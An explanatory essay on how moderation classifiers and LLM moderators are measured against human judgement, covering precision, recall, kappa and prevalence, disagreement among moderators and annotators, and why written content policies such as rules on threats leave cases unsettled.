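# Can a classifier match a human moderator's judgement of harmful content?

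## What does a moderation classifier do, and how is its agreement with a human measured?

Content moderation means finding and acting on material that breaks an online service's rules. The material can be a post, an image, a video or a message typed to a chatbot. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) quotes the definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers deleting a post, showing it to fewer people, cutting off the income it earns and suspending its author's account.

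Moderators, who may be paid or volunteer, apply a policy, the written rules on what a service does not accept. But users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and no staff could look at all of it. So a moderation classifier makes the first pass. It is a program that labels content as violating or not violating a policy, usually by giving it a score.

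The usual test of a moderation classifier compares its labels with the labels people gave the same content. People do not always agree, which makes it harder to settle on a standard. Even with a settled standard, the comparison is easy to get wrong because nearly everything on a large service is harmless.

### One comment, from upload to appeal

In an invented example, a town councillor posts a photo of her new house, and a stranger comments, "Hope you've got good locks." The policy forbids threats of violence but doesn't specify whether a remark like this counts as one.

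Software checks the comment as soon as the stranger submits it. The comment contains no words from a list of banned terms. A classifier for threats then gives it a score of 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separate system uses the score to decide what happens to the comment. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes this split on Facebook and Instagram, where one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and another system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human team. The simplest version of the second system has two thresholds, which are scores above which it takes a set action. For example, a service might immediately delete anything above 0.95, send anything between 0.5 and 0.95 to a moderator (this is escalation) and leave the rest alone. At 0.64, the comment goes to a moderator.

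The comment may wait a while for review. Meta orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to violate the policy (*How Meta prioritizes content for review*, 2024). A comment that forty people have seen ranks low for spread, whatever its author meant. Meta also routes cases to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge (*How technology helps prioritize review*, 2022). Suppose the moderator who gets this comment looks at the stranger's profile and finds eleven other comments to the same councillor that week. She takes the comment down and records which rule it broke. On Meta's services, engineers also use that record to train the classifiers.

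The stranger can appeal. Meta has kept user reports and appeals while it moves to newer AI systems, and according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. In the EU he can also take the dispute to an outside settlement body. If the classifier had returned 0.3, none of this would have happened unless somebody reported the comment.

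AI now does some of the review that this sequence assigns to humans. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June, citing the news site Axios, that AI already did half of Meta's content review. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) added that the company was rerouting more of its human-review requests to large language models. A case that the first program leaves undecided may well go to a second program instead of a person.

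### Three kinds of filter

The oldest and cheapest filters check posts against a list. A word list catches any post that contains a listed term. For images and videos, software computes a short code from each file, called a fingerprint, and compares it with the codes of files that moderators have already removed. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Common Automation Models* describes a looser version that also catches near-duplicates; services use it against banned viral videos, copyright infringement and spam.

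Matching works extremely well on repeated content but badly when a small change matters. Meta gives the example of a misleading headline about public health. A screenshot of the headline with a computer's menu bar across the top should match the original, but a copy with two words changed to make the headline true should not. A filter loose enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the corrected headline. A word list can't catch the comment about locks because the comment contains none of the listed words.

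Filters of the second kind are models trained on labelled examples. People mark thousands or millions of texts as acceptable or not, and the model learns to reproduce those marks on new texts. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that other companies' software could call from 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and lists the New York Times and Vox Media among its users. A website sends a short text and receives a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. There are separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and so on.

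Each website decides how to use the score. The comment software in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* by default rejects anything that scores above 0.8, and it skips the check if no score arrives within 300 milliseconds. Discourse, a program for running forums, uses one threshold to ask writers to reconsider before posting and a separate setting to flag posts. According to its documentation, the standard toxicity model flags an affectionate message that contains a swear word, but the severe toxicity model does not.

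Google's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, so 0.8 would mean an 80% chance. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the score has such a stable meaning. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a much higher share than in real comment sections. It also retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of text snippets with a later version, the number above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%, so a threshold chosen for one version of a model can't be assumed to work for another.

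Jigsaw is closing Perspective, and the last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with migration, and it attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

Much of that demand has gone to the third kind of filter, a large language model that reads the policy and the content together. The image-sharing site Pinterest runs one every day. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), the model receives about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) of policy and instructions, plus roughly 400 for each image with its title and description. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Unlike Perspective, such a model is given the rules directly. Most older classifiers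 never had the policy text as an input, as Wisniak points out; they learned from the decisions of people who had read it. With a language model, staff can rewrite the rule and run the new version the same day, though how well the model follows it depends on its training.

Processing all this text costs money, so platforms still use cheaper filters. Wisniak describes a system in which simple tools handle spam and other easy cases and pass harder ones to a language model. Social platforms therefore tend to check uploads against fingerprints and word lists, score what is left with trained classifiers, and use language models on uncertain cases or on samples. Pinterest runs its model on samples to measure how much bad content people see.

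Any of the three kinds of filter can check a user's message to a chatbot or the model's reply. A human moderator is rarely practical for either, because the user expects a reply within seconds. Salesforce's *Access Models API with Apex* covers both the risk that users may type toxic language into a prompt and the risk that the model may produce it. By default, the company's software scores each generated response and passes the score and a flag to the developer, who decides what to do.

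### Counting agreement

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI moderation often fails on nuance, and Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both claims are hard to assess without knowing what counts as a mistake and how many posts were checked.

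A test starts with reference labels, which the testers treat as correct. These usually come from experts or from a majority of annotators, people who label content for training or testing and may not be moderators. Suppose 100,000 posts have reference labels, and 1,000 of them violate the policy. The classifier flags 90% of the violating posts and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
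|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, here 900 out of 1,890, or 47.6%. More than half the flags are wrong, even though the classifier flags only 1% of harmless posts, because prevalence is low. Prevalence is the share of all content that violates the policy. Here it is 1%, so there are 99,000 harmless posts, and flagging 1% of them produces 990 false flags.

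Many papers combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, which *Case as Judge* (2026) defines as twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, F1 is 0.62. When a classifier gives no answer, *Case as Judge* counts the abstention as a miss. Another test could reasonably leave abstentions out, which could give the same system a better score.

Accuracy, the share of all posts on which the classifier and the reference label agree, gives a far more flattering figure of 98.9%. But a program that approves every post without looking at it would score higher, at 99%, because it agrees with the reference labels on all 99,000 harmless posts.

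Cohen's kappa is meant to fix this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The reference labels mark 1% of posts as violating, and the classifier flags 1.89%. If the classifier flagged posts at random, both would mark the same post as violating about 0.02% of the time (1% × 1.89%) and both would pass the same post about 97.13% of the time (99% × 98.11%). Chance agreement is therefore 97.15%. The classifier's observed agreement is 98.91%, which is 1.76 points above chance out of a possible 2.85. Kappa is the ratio of these two numbers, about 0.62. For the program that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 99%, so kappa is zero.

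A score of 0.62 counts as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, which applies that label to anything from 0.61 to 0.80 and is set out in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026). I would not rely on that label, or advise a buyer of moderation software to.

Kappa drops as prevalence moves away from 50%, a common criticism that *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) repeats. A kappa from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to agreement on a live feed. If the classifier's two error rates stay the same, kappa rises to 0.89 and precision to 98.9% on a test set in which half the posts violate the policy. When one post in a thousand does, they fall to 0.15 and 8%.

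One proposed remedy, the prevalence-adjusted kappa, depends only on observed agreement. For two labels, it is twice the observed agreement, minus one. In the example, the classifier gets 0.978 and the program that approves everything gets 0.980, so the program again scores higher than the classifier.

Human annotators can also have high raw agreement with each other but a much lower kappa. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators marked posts as scams or as adult content, and raw agreement was above 97% for both categories. A version of kappa for more than two judges averaged 0.71 across languages for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently.

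In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the moderator was Haiku, an Anthropic language model. It rated 1.25 million comments from news sites and flagged 22.3% of them. It caught 65.1% of the comments labelled toxic in the reference data and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others, for a kappa of 0.25. These rates imply that about 7.6% of the comments were toxic and that about 22% of the flags were correct. Accuracy would be about 80%, compared with 92% for approving every comment.

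### Moving the threshold

A service that is unhappy with its classifier's error rates can move the threshold. The middle row below is the worked example. The other two rows are invented, but they show what typically happens when a service raises or lowers the threshold on the same classifier.

| Threshold | Violating posts caught | Violating posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa |
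|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 300 | 198 | 78.0% | 99.5% | 0.74 |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 990 | 47.6% | 98.9% | 0.62 |
| Low | 970 | 30 | 4,950 | 16.4% | 95.0% | 0.27 |

Reducing one kind of error increases the other because the scores of harmful and harmless posts overlap. A classifier that sees only the text gives "Hope you've got good locks" a score of 0.64, whether a stalker or the councillor's brother wrote it. A threshold of 0.6 flags both comments, and a threshold of 0.7 flags neither. To reduce both errors at once, the service needs a better classifier, or one that also sees the thread and the history between the two people.

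Accuracy and kappa give equal weight to a missed threat and a deleted joke, so it would be a mistake to pick the top row just because it scores best on both. A service might accept the bottom row for threats, if it has moderators to check 5,920 flags, and the top row for swearing, where it deletes automatically and a miss does little damage.

### What platforms publish

A live service doesn't have reference labels for every post, so each measure needs its own sample. Precision is easy to estimate by having people relabel a sample of the posts the service acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this procedure, sometimes with two reviewers per post and a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures cover decisions by both human reviewers and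 software, so they are not the precision of a classifier alone.

Meta has also said that it removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. That can be true even if precision is 91%, meaning 9% of removals are wrong, because the first figure is a share of all content and precision is calculated only from removals. In the worked example, wrong flags are 1% of all posts and 52% of all flags.

Recall is harder to measure, since it requires a search through posts that nobody flagged. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports such a search of Bluesky, a social network whose posts are open to researchers. Among posts that the service had flagged, precision was 0.837. In a random sample of all posts, recall was 0.222, so the service had missed more than three-quarters of the posts that most annotators called unsafe. A random sample contains few violations when violations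 are rare, so the recall figure is probably the less reliable of the two, but the gap between them is still very wide.

Platforms more often publish a proactive rate, which is the share of the content they act on that their technology found before anyone reported it. This is easy to mistake for recall, but it leaves out violating content that the platform never acts on. Meta's *How technology detects violations* claims a proactive rate of more than 90% for most kinds of violation. If a classifier caught 222 of 1,000 violating posts and users reported ten more, its proactive rate would be 96%, but its recall would be 22%. Meta acknowledged this limitation in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), where it called prevalence the more important measure.

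Prevalence in this sense is the share of views that go to violating content. Dobi and colleagues calculate it by dividing the views of violating content on a given day by the views of all content, so one post seen by a million people counts as much as a million posts seen once each. Meta's *Prevalence metric* uses the same idea, and the company's figure for adult nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07% to 0.08%. This figure covers what people saw despite moderation, so it can't be used in place of the 1% in the worked example, which is a share of posts before any filtering.

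Errors in labelling the sampled views distort the result. If Pinterest's language model had the error rates of the worked example, it would mark 1.89% of views as violating when the true figure was 1%. Dobi and colleagues include a standard correction, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured figure and divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. In this example, (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives exactly 1%. The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, which Pinterest estimates by comparing the model's labels with those of its own policy experts.

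Human labels can also shift. At the end of 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the change to new training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples.

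## Whose judgement should the classifier match, and how far do people agree?

Every test of a moderation classifier depends on who supplied the reference labels. In the invented case of the councillor, the moderator took down "Hope you've got good locks" as a threat. The person who wrote the policy might overrule her, because the rule was only meant to cover explicit threats of violence. If two other moderators would both leave the comment up, a majority vote would also overrule her. The councillor, whose house the comment refers to, may still think it is plainly a threat.

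A company could compare its classifier's decisions with those of an individual moderator, the expert who wrote the policy, the majority of a panel, or the people a post affects. A classifier can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Researchers who use a majority of annotators usually have only three to five per item, according to Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) in *DICES Dataset*.

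### One moderator against another

Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, knew of only two studies that had directly measured how often working moderators agree. Both were on Reddit, where volunteers moderate each forum, or subreddit. The researchers showed moderators comments from two large discussion forums. When two moderators labelled the same comment, they disagreed 23% of the time in one study (222 comments, kappa 0.46) and 13% of the time in the other (134 comments). The moderators' labels differed more often from what had actually happened to the comments, 28% of the time in the first study and 26% in the second.

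Moderators may disagree more on the posts that matter most. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a Reddit study with the same kappa of 0.46, in which moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. On these numbers, a classifier that agrees with one moderator 80% of the time does about as well as another moderator would.

Moderation logs give a much bigger sample. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, collected five years of logs from 24 subreddits, with about 4.3 million approvals and removals. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, including bots, took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases made up 13.54% of all actions. They present this as one case in seven, which looks too high because each disputed case contains at least two actions. The 578,251 disputed actions can therefore cover at most about 289,000 comments,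 or about 8% of the 3.7 million in the logs.

However, a log only records a disagreement if a second moderator reviewed the comment. The 4.3 million actions covered 3.7 million comments, so most comments got a single action, and nobody knows how often moderators would have disagreed about those.

In many of the disputes, a person was correcting a bot. In 93% of the sequences that began with a bot and ended with a person, the bot removed the comment and the person put it straight back. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases, about twice its share of undisputed ones, which makes sense because moderators have to guess a troll's intent. When two people contradicted each other, the second had on average been a moderator for 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experts correct novices, but 51 days isn't long, and they had already decided to treat the last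 action in each case as the correct one. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so calmer forums may have fewer disputes.

There is less public evidence about paid reviewers. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared AI models with professionals who sort videos for advertisers. Professional reviewers also supplied the reference labels, so the human score partly measures how far professionals agree with each other. Meta gives no figure for how often the people who double-check its removals disagree.

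### The policy expert and the crowd

Aroyo and colleagues compared experts with a large crowd, using 350 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They hired 123 raters in the United States and dropped 19 for poor work. Each of the remaining 104 answered 16 questions about every conversation, on topics including direct harm, bias, misinformation, politics and the endorsement of brands or celebrities. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's judgement of the conversation counted as "unsafe". A third of the ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were safe, and the rest were unsure.

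The same conversations went to in-house experts, who write the guidelines for raters. One expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five verified the label. The experts' labels differed from the crowd majority on 34% of conversations. On 30% only the experts said "unsafe", and on 4% only the crowd did. A classifier that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would therefore match the crowd majority on 66% of conversations.

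Experts are sometimes less strict than amateurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had training.

The gap can also be much smaller. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers from the crowd-work site Prolific labelled TikTok content for hate speech. An independent expert labelled 120 of the items without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% on items where the crowd was unanimous. The task probably explains part of the difference from the chatbot study. The TikTok expert and the crowd both answered two questions, what an item referred to and whether it was negative. The chatbot raters had 16 chances to say "yes", on conversations that testers had designed to be difficult.

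Even with two simple questions, the crowd workers often disagreed with each other. Pairs agreed on over 90% of items about clear-cut topics but on only 56–69% of items about the most contested ones. They agreed more about what an item referred to than about whether it was negative. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, annotators in several countries sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, with an overall kappa of 0.50.

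### Three moderators and a vote

Suppose three moderators are each right 85% of the time, where "right" means deciding as the policy's author would. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one moderator's mistake on a comment doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong.

Suppose three moderators label a post as harmful or not, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree when both are right (0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%) or both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%), so they agree 74.5% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right (61.4%) or exactly two are (32.5%), which is 93.9% of the time. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 15% for a single moderator to 6.1%.

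A classifier that is right 88% of the time, again with independent errors, would agree with the majority on 0.88 × 0.939 + 0.12 × 0.061 = 83.4% of cases. A fourth moderator, also right 85% of the time, would agree with the majority on 80.7%. The classifier is more accurate than a single moderator but much less accurate than the majority of three, which is right 93.9% of the time, so whether it can be called better than human moderators depends on which comparison is used.

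The result also depends on which moderator the testers compare with the classifier. If they pick one of the three panel members instead of a fourth moderator, she agrees with the majority 87.3% of the time, and the classifier appears to do worse than she does. She has an unfair advantage because her own vote helps decide the majority.

Real moderators are unlikely to make independent errors, because they read the same guidelines and may all misread the same slang. Suppose that every moderator makes the same mistake on 10% of comments, that their errors on the rest are independent, and that each is still right 85% of the time overall.

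| | Independent errors | Same mistake on 10% of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Two moderators agree | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| The majority is right | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| Fourth moderator agrees with the majority | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Classifier with independent errors agrees with the majority | 83.4% | 79.8% |
| Classifier that shares the moderators' mistake agrees with the majority | n/a | 97.2% |

The moderators now agree more often, but their majority decision is right less often. A company that tracked only agreement among its staff would think its standard had improved. The classifier with independent errors is still right 88% of the time, more often than any single moderator, but it now looks much worse than the fourth moderator. The classifier in the last row is also right 88% of the time, but it gets an almost perfect score because it shares the moderators' mistake, which it may have learned from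 their past decisions.

This makes it hard to check whether to trust a majority. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* defends its crowd majority because the expert agreed with the crowd more than crowd workers agreed with each other. But in both columns of the table, the fourth moderator agrees with the majority more than two moderators agree with each other. The check would give the same result if the expert and the crowd shared a mistake.

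### Who sits on the panel

People with similar beliefs tend to label content similarly. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts contained swearing that attacked nobody, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. The participants then answered questions about their identity and beliefs.

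Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings for racism. The correlation was −0.57, so this score accounts for about a third of the variation between raters. The correlation was −0.44 for conservative politics and +0.53 for the belief that hate speech does harm. The raters' own race mattered much less. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, and the two groups' ratings for racism did not differ significantly. A company could therefore balance its panel by race and still get ratings that are heavily skewed by the raters' beliefs.

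A second study, in which six annotators rated each of 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of prejudiced posts. Sap and colleagues also looked at Perspective, the toxicity model that Jigsaw is closing. Its scores for prejudiced posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale than to those of people who scored low.

Neither study gave participants a definition of toxicity, because the researchers wanted to know what people perceive. Moderators with a rulebook might agree more, but perhaps not much more, since Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement between annotators. Political differences may also be smaller than people assume. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) report that partisans agree on which hate speech to censor without knowing that they do. Their paper is cited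 in *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), which connects gaps in who does the labelling to unequal protection from perceived toxicity.

A service could instead ask the people a post is about, but they disagree among themselves too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* is about slurs reclaimed by the groups they insult. Its researchers expected low agreement within each community, and they argue that sorting annotators into insiders and outsiders misses the range of views among the insiders. Which group agrees most can also depend on how agreement is measured. In the chatbot study by Aroyo and colleagues, Latino raters agreed with each other most on one statistic, and white raters did on two others.

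Another option is to let each person set their own standard. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool that lets YouTube creators write filters for the comments on their own videos and correct them later. Ten creators used it for three weeks. A filter like this has to match the judgement of only one person, but that is still difficult because people often start with a vague idea of what they want to block and change it as they notice mistakes. Such a filter could hide the comment about locks from the councillor, but the service would still have to decide whether the stranger broke its rules.

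### Counting the people in the minority

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. Gordon and colleagues worked out how much this makes classifiers look better than they are, using a Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million comments, each with four to ten annotator ratings of toxic or not toxic.

They first had to separate real disagreement from slips. The collection includes about 100,000 labels from people who rated the same comment more than once. Let *p* be the chance that a label differs from the answer the annotator would usually give. Two labels from one person conflict when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction, *r*, is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

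*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) ÷ 2.

On comments where the vote split about 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 17.6%. The method then corrects the vote for these slips. For a yes-or-no question, the corrected share is (observed share − *p*) ÷ (1 − 2*p*), which turns a 60 to 40 vote into roughly 65 to 35. The researchers drew new labels from these corrected splits and scored classifiers against them, so each person who really disagreed with a classifier lowered its score.

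ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. A popular type of model had a ROC AUC of 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the corrected ones. Its recall fell from 82.7% to 49.9%, while its precision barely changed (52.7% to 51.4%).

They also tested an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and so by definition gets a perfect score on an ordinary test. Against the corrected labels, its AUC was 0.734, its precision 77.4% and its recall 49.4%. About half of individual "toxic" judgements therefore came from people in the minority. The real model could still have improved on precision, but further training to match the majority would not have recovered those judgements. For comparison, the imaginary classifier was still 99.7% accurate in identifying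 which meaning of a word a sentence used.

The exact numbers depend on how the researchers estimate slips. A second method put the imaginary classifier's AUC at 0.806, and with no correction for slips it was 0.697. These scores aren't quite an upper limit on AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe them as the best that any classifier could achieve. The imaginary classifier only answers yes or no, and one that ranked comments by how many people objected to them could get a higher AUC. But a service has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and on a split vote either choice will go against a lot of people.

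### When reviewers get better training

The human standard can also change even when the rules stay the same. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose because better-trained labellers recognised more of it, not because the amount had increased.

It happened again on a larger scale a year later. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) showed higher prevalence of adult nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed the rises largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow. It gave the same explanation when adult nudity on Instagram rose again at the end of that year.

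That last increase was about 50%. If training and workflow explain all of it, the earlier labels left out roughly a third of the violating views that the newer ones include. A classifier that matched the earlier labels perfectly would have missed those views too, and its measured recall would have dropped when the labels changed, even though the software hadn't. Meta's explanation is plausible, but the company hasn't published figures separating the effect of training from a real increase in nudity.

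Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of harmful content, and that its next reports would reflect this. If this AI makes the same mistakes as the AI that moderates content, those mistakes won't show up in the published figures.

### One standard or several?

The best argument for a single standard is fairness to users. As Koshy and colleagues point out, people feel singled out when a moderator removes their post and leaves similar ones up, and they can't learn a forum's rules from contradictory decisions. A panel vote on every case would help, but volunteer teams don't have the time. The *Venire* system predicts which cases will split a team and recommends only those for a vote. In a simulation on a large set of toxicity labels, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, where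 crowd workers enforced a real subreddit rule, 60% of cases had to go to a panel to get the same result.

Others think a single label throws away information. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls it a gross oversimplification to treat disagreement as something to minimise, and traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. All of these could divide a panel on the comment about locks. Some people take hints of violence more seriously than others, the sentence is ambiguous, and a moderator who hasn't seen the stranger's eleven other comments is judging a different case from one who has. In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) measure disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all annotators agree and highest when they divide evenly, and they flag the high-scoring items as ethically uncertain.

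Small panels are bad at detecting disagreement. If the public is evenly divided on a comment, three randomly chosen people will be unanimous a quarter of the time. In a test with three annotators per item, some very controversial comments will therefore appear clear-cut.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The person who posted a comment needs one answer about it, and it should be the same answer anyone else would get. A tester, who already has the individual votes, can still keep them and report results separately for unanimous and divided items. Reporting only agreement with the majority leaves that information out. Developers can use the votes too, since some training methods predict each annotator's answer instead of the majority's.

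The policy expert's reading is the best standard for the moderation decision itself, because users can only be expected to follow the rules a service has set. A panel vote is a cheaper way to estimate that reading, and the people a post affects can best influence decisions when the company writes the rule. But this assumes that the expert has an answer, and whoever wrote the rule on threats may never have considered a remark like "Hope you've got good locks".

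## Why does no written policy settle every case?

The service could add a line about locks to its rule on threats. That would settle the councillor's case, but it wouldn't cover another stranger asking whether her smoke alarm works.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why written rules leave some cases unsettled in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates are like cars in some ways and unlike them in others, and a park keeper can't tell from the word "vehicle" which ways matter. Hart called this open texture. A general term has clear cases, where people agree that it applies, and unclear ones, where somebody has to choose whether to apply it. Guidelines on how to interpret the rule can help, but they also use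 general terms, so they have unclear cases too.

Better drafting can't remove the problem, because rule makers don't know every situation that will come up and so haven't decided what they want in all of them. The people who banned vehicles wanted quiet, and they gave up cars and buses to get it. They never weighed quiet against a child's fun in an electric toy car, so the keeper has no answer to look up. The policy expert likewise hasn't decided what she wants done about the remark about locks, and she has to make a new decision when somebody asks her.

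Others have drawn stronger conclusions. According to *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, a set of university notes, the legal realists argued from the need for interpretation that laws can't be rules at all, and Hart wanted to prove them wrong. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Hart's 1958 debate with Lon Fuller, who insisted that a rule's wording could never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck that some citizens want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but it makes no noise.

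### Rules and standards

Policy writers can choose how much to leave open. A precise rule names something anyone can recognise, such as which side of the road to drive on. A broad standard, such as the legal duty to take "due care", leaves people to work out what it requires, and a court may correct them afterwards. Hart thought precise rules work best where one fact nearly always outweighs the others. His example is killing, where the exceptions are few and easy to state. Due care is harder to reduce to a precise rule because precautions have drawbacks and nobody can list in advance all the situations that call for them.

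In moderation, "do not post another person's home address" is close to a precise rule, while "do not harass people" is a standard. The address rule is easy to apply, but it also catches a customer who recommends a restaurant and gives its address when the owner lives upstairs. Under the harassment standard, moderators could allow that recommendation, but two moderators might apply the standard differently.

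Large platforms tend to give frontline reviewers precise rules. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, explains that most of these reviewers aren't allowed to use discretion, so their policies become exacting and accumulate edge cases. Reddit prefers looser rules. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), O'Herlihy and Català, who both work for Reddit, say this is deliberate, because very specific rules can create loopholes and looser ones can cover situations nobody expected.

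### Four gaps in a rule against threats

Some gaps come from vague terms. "Threat" is vague because it is unclear how strong a hint has to be before it counts as one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) separates vagueness from ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even if a policy writer specifies emotional harm, the term is still vague, because moderators have to decide how much distress is enough.

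Two rules can also conflict. If a policy protects criticism of elected officials and bans threats, a comment that voters should "run her out of town" might fall under both rules. Unless the policy ranks them, a moderator can follow either.

Even without a direct conflict between rules, people may disagree about which rule matters. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two AI models applying Bluesky's policy. When the models disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules. For example, one labelled a crude post about Christians as intolerance, and the other as rudeness. Human judges chose the better decision in such disputes, but they agreed with each other only weakly (kappa 0.27). They would probably agree more on ordinary posts than on these disputed ones.

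Sometimes the deciding fact is outside the post. The stranger's eleven other comments make the remark about locks look like a threat, but they aren't part of that post. A policy can tell moderators to consider a user's history, but they can do so only if they can see it.

There are also cases that nobody foresaw. The stranger might stop commenting and instead leave a five-star review for a locksmith on the councillor's street, tagging her in it. The people who wrote the rule on threats are unlikely to have thought of reviews.

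Adding wording to a policy can clarify a vague term or rank two conflicting rules, but it can't supply a missing fact, and it usually addresses an unforeseen case only after somebody has posted it.

### A ban on praising violence

Suppose a service starts with one short rule, "Remove posts that praise violence."

Facebook once mistakenly took down an Urdu-language report that the Taliban were reopening schools for women and girls, under its rule against praising extremist groups. A rule against praising violence could similarly lead moderators to remove a local newspaper's report that a man has shot the mayor, because it quotes a bystander who calls him a hero. If the policy team added an exception for news, it could also protect a page called Valley Truth News that posts only admiring quotes about the gunman. The team could limit the exception to established outlets, but then a student who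 witnesses a massacre and reports what the killers' supporters shouted would lose her post.

Next, a father writes, "My toddler bit the dentist today. Never been prouder." His post praises violence, so the team exempts jokes. Somebody then comments "Comedy gold, who's next?" under a video of a man punching a councillor. The commenter says he was joking, which may be true, so a moderator still has to judge whether the exemption applies.

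A history teacher posts Thomas Jefferson's remark that the tree of liberty must be refreshed from time to time with the blood of patriots and tyrants. The moderation team exempts historical quotations. The exemption also protects a militia member who posts the remark above a photo of the state capitol on the morning of an armed march, and anyone who posts extracts from Hitler's speeches.

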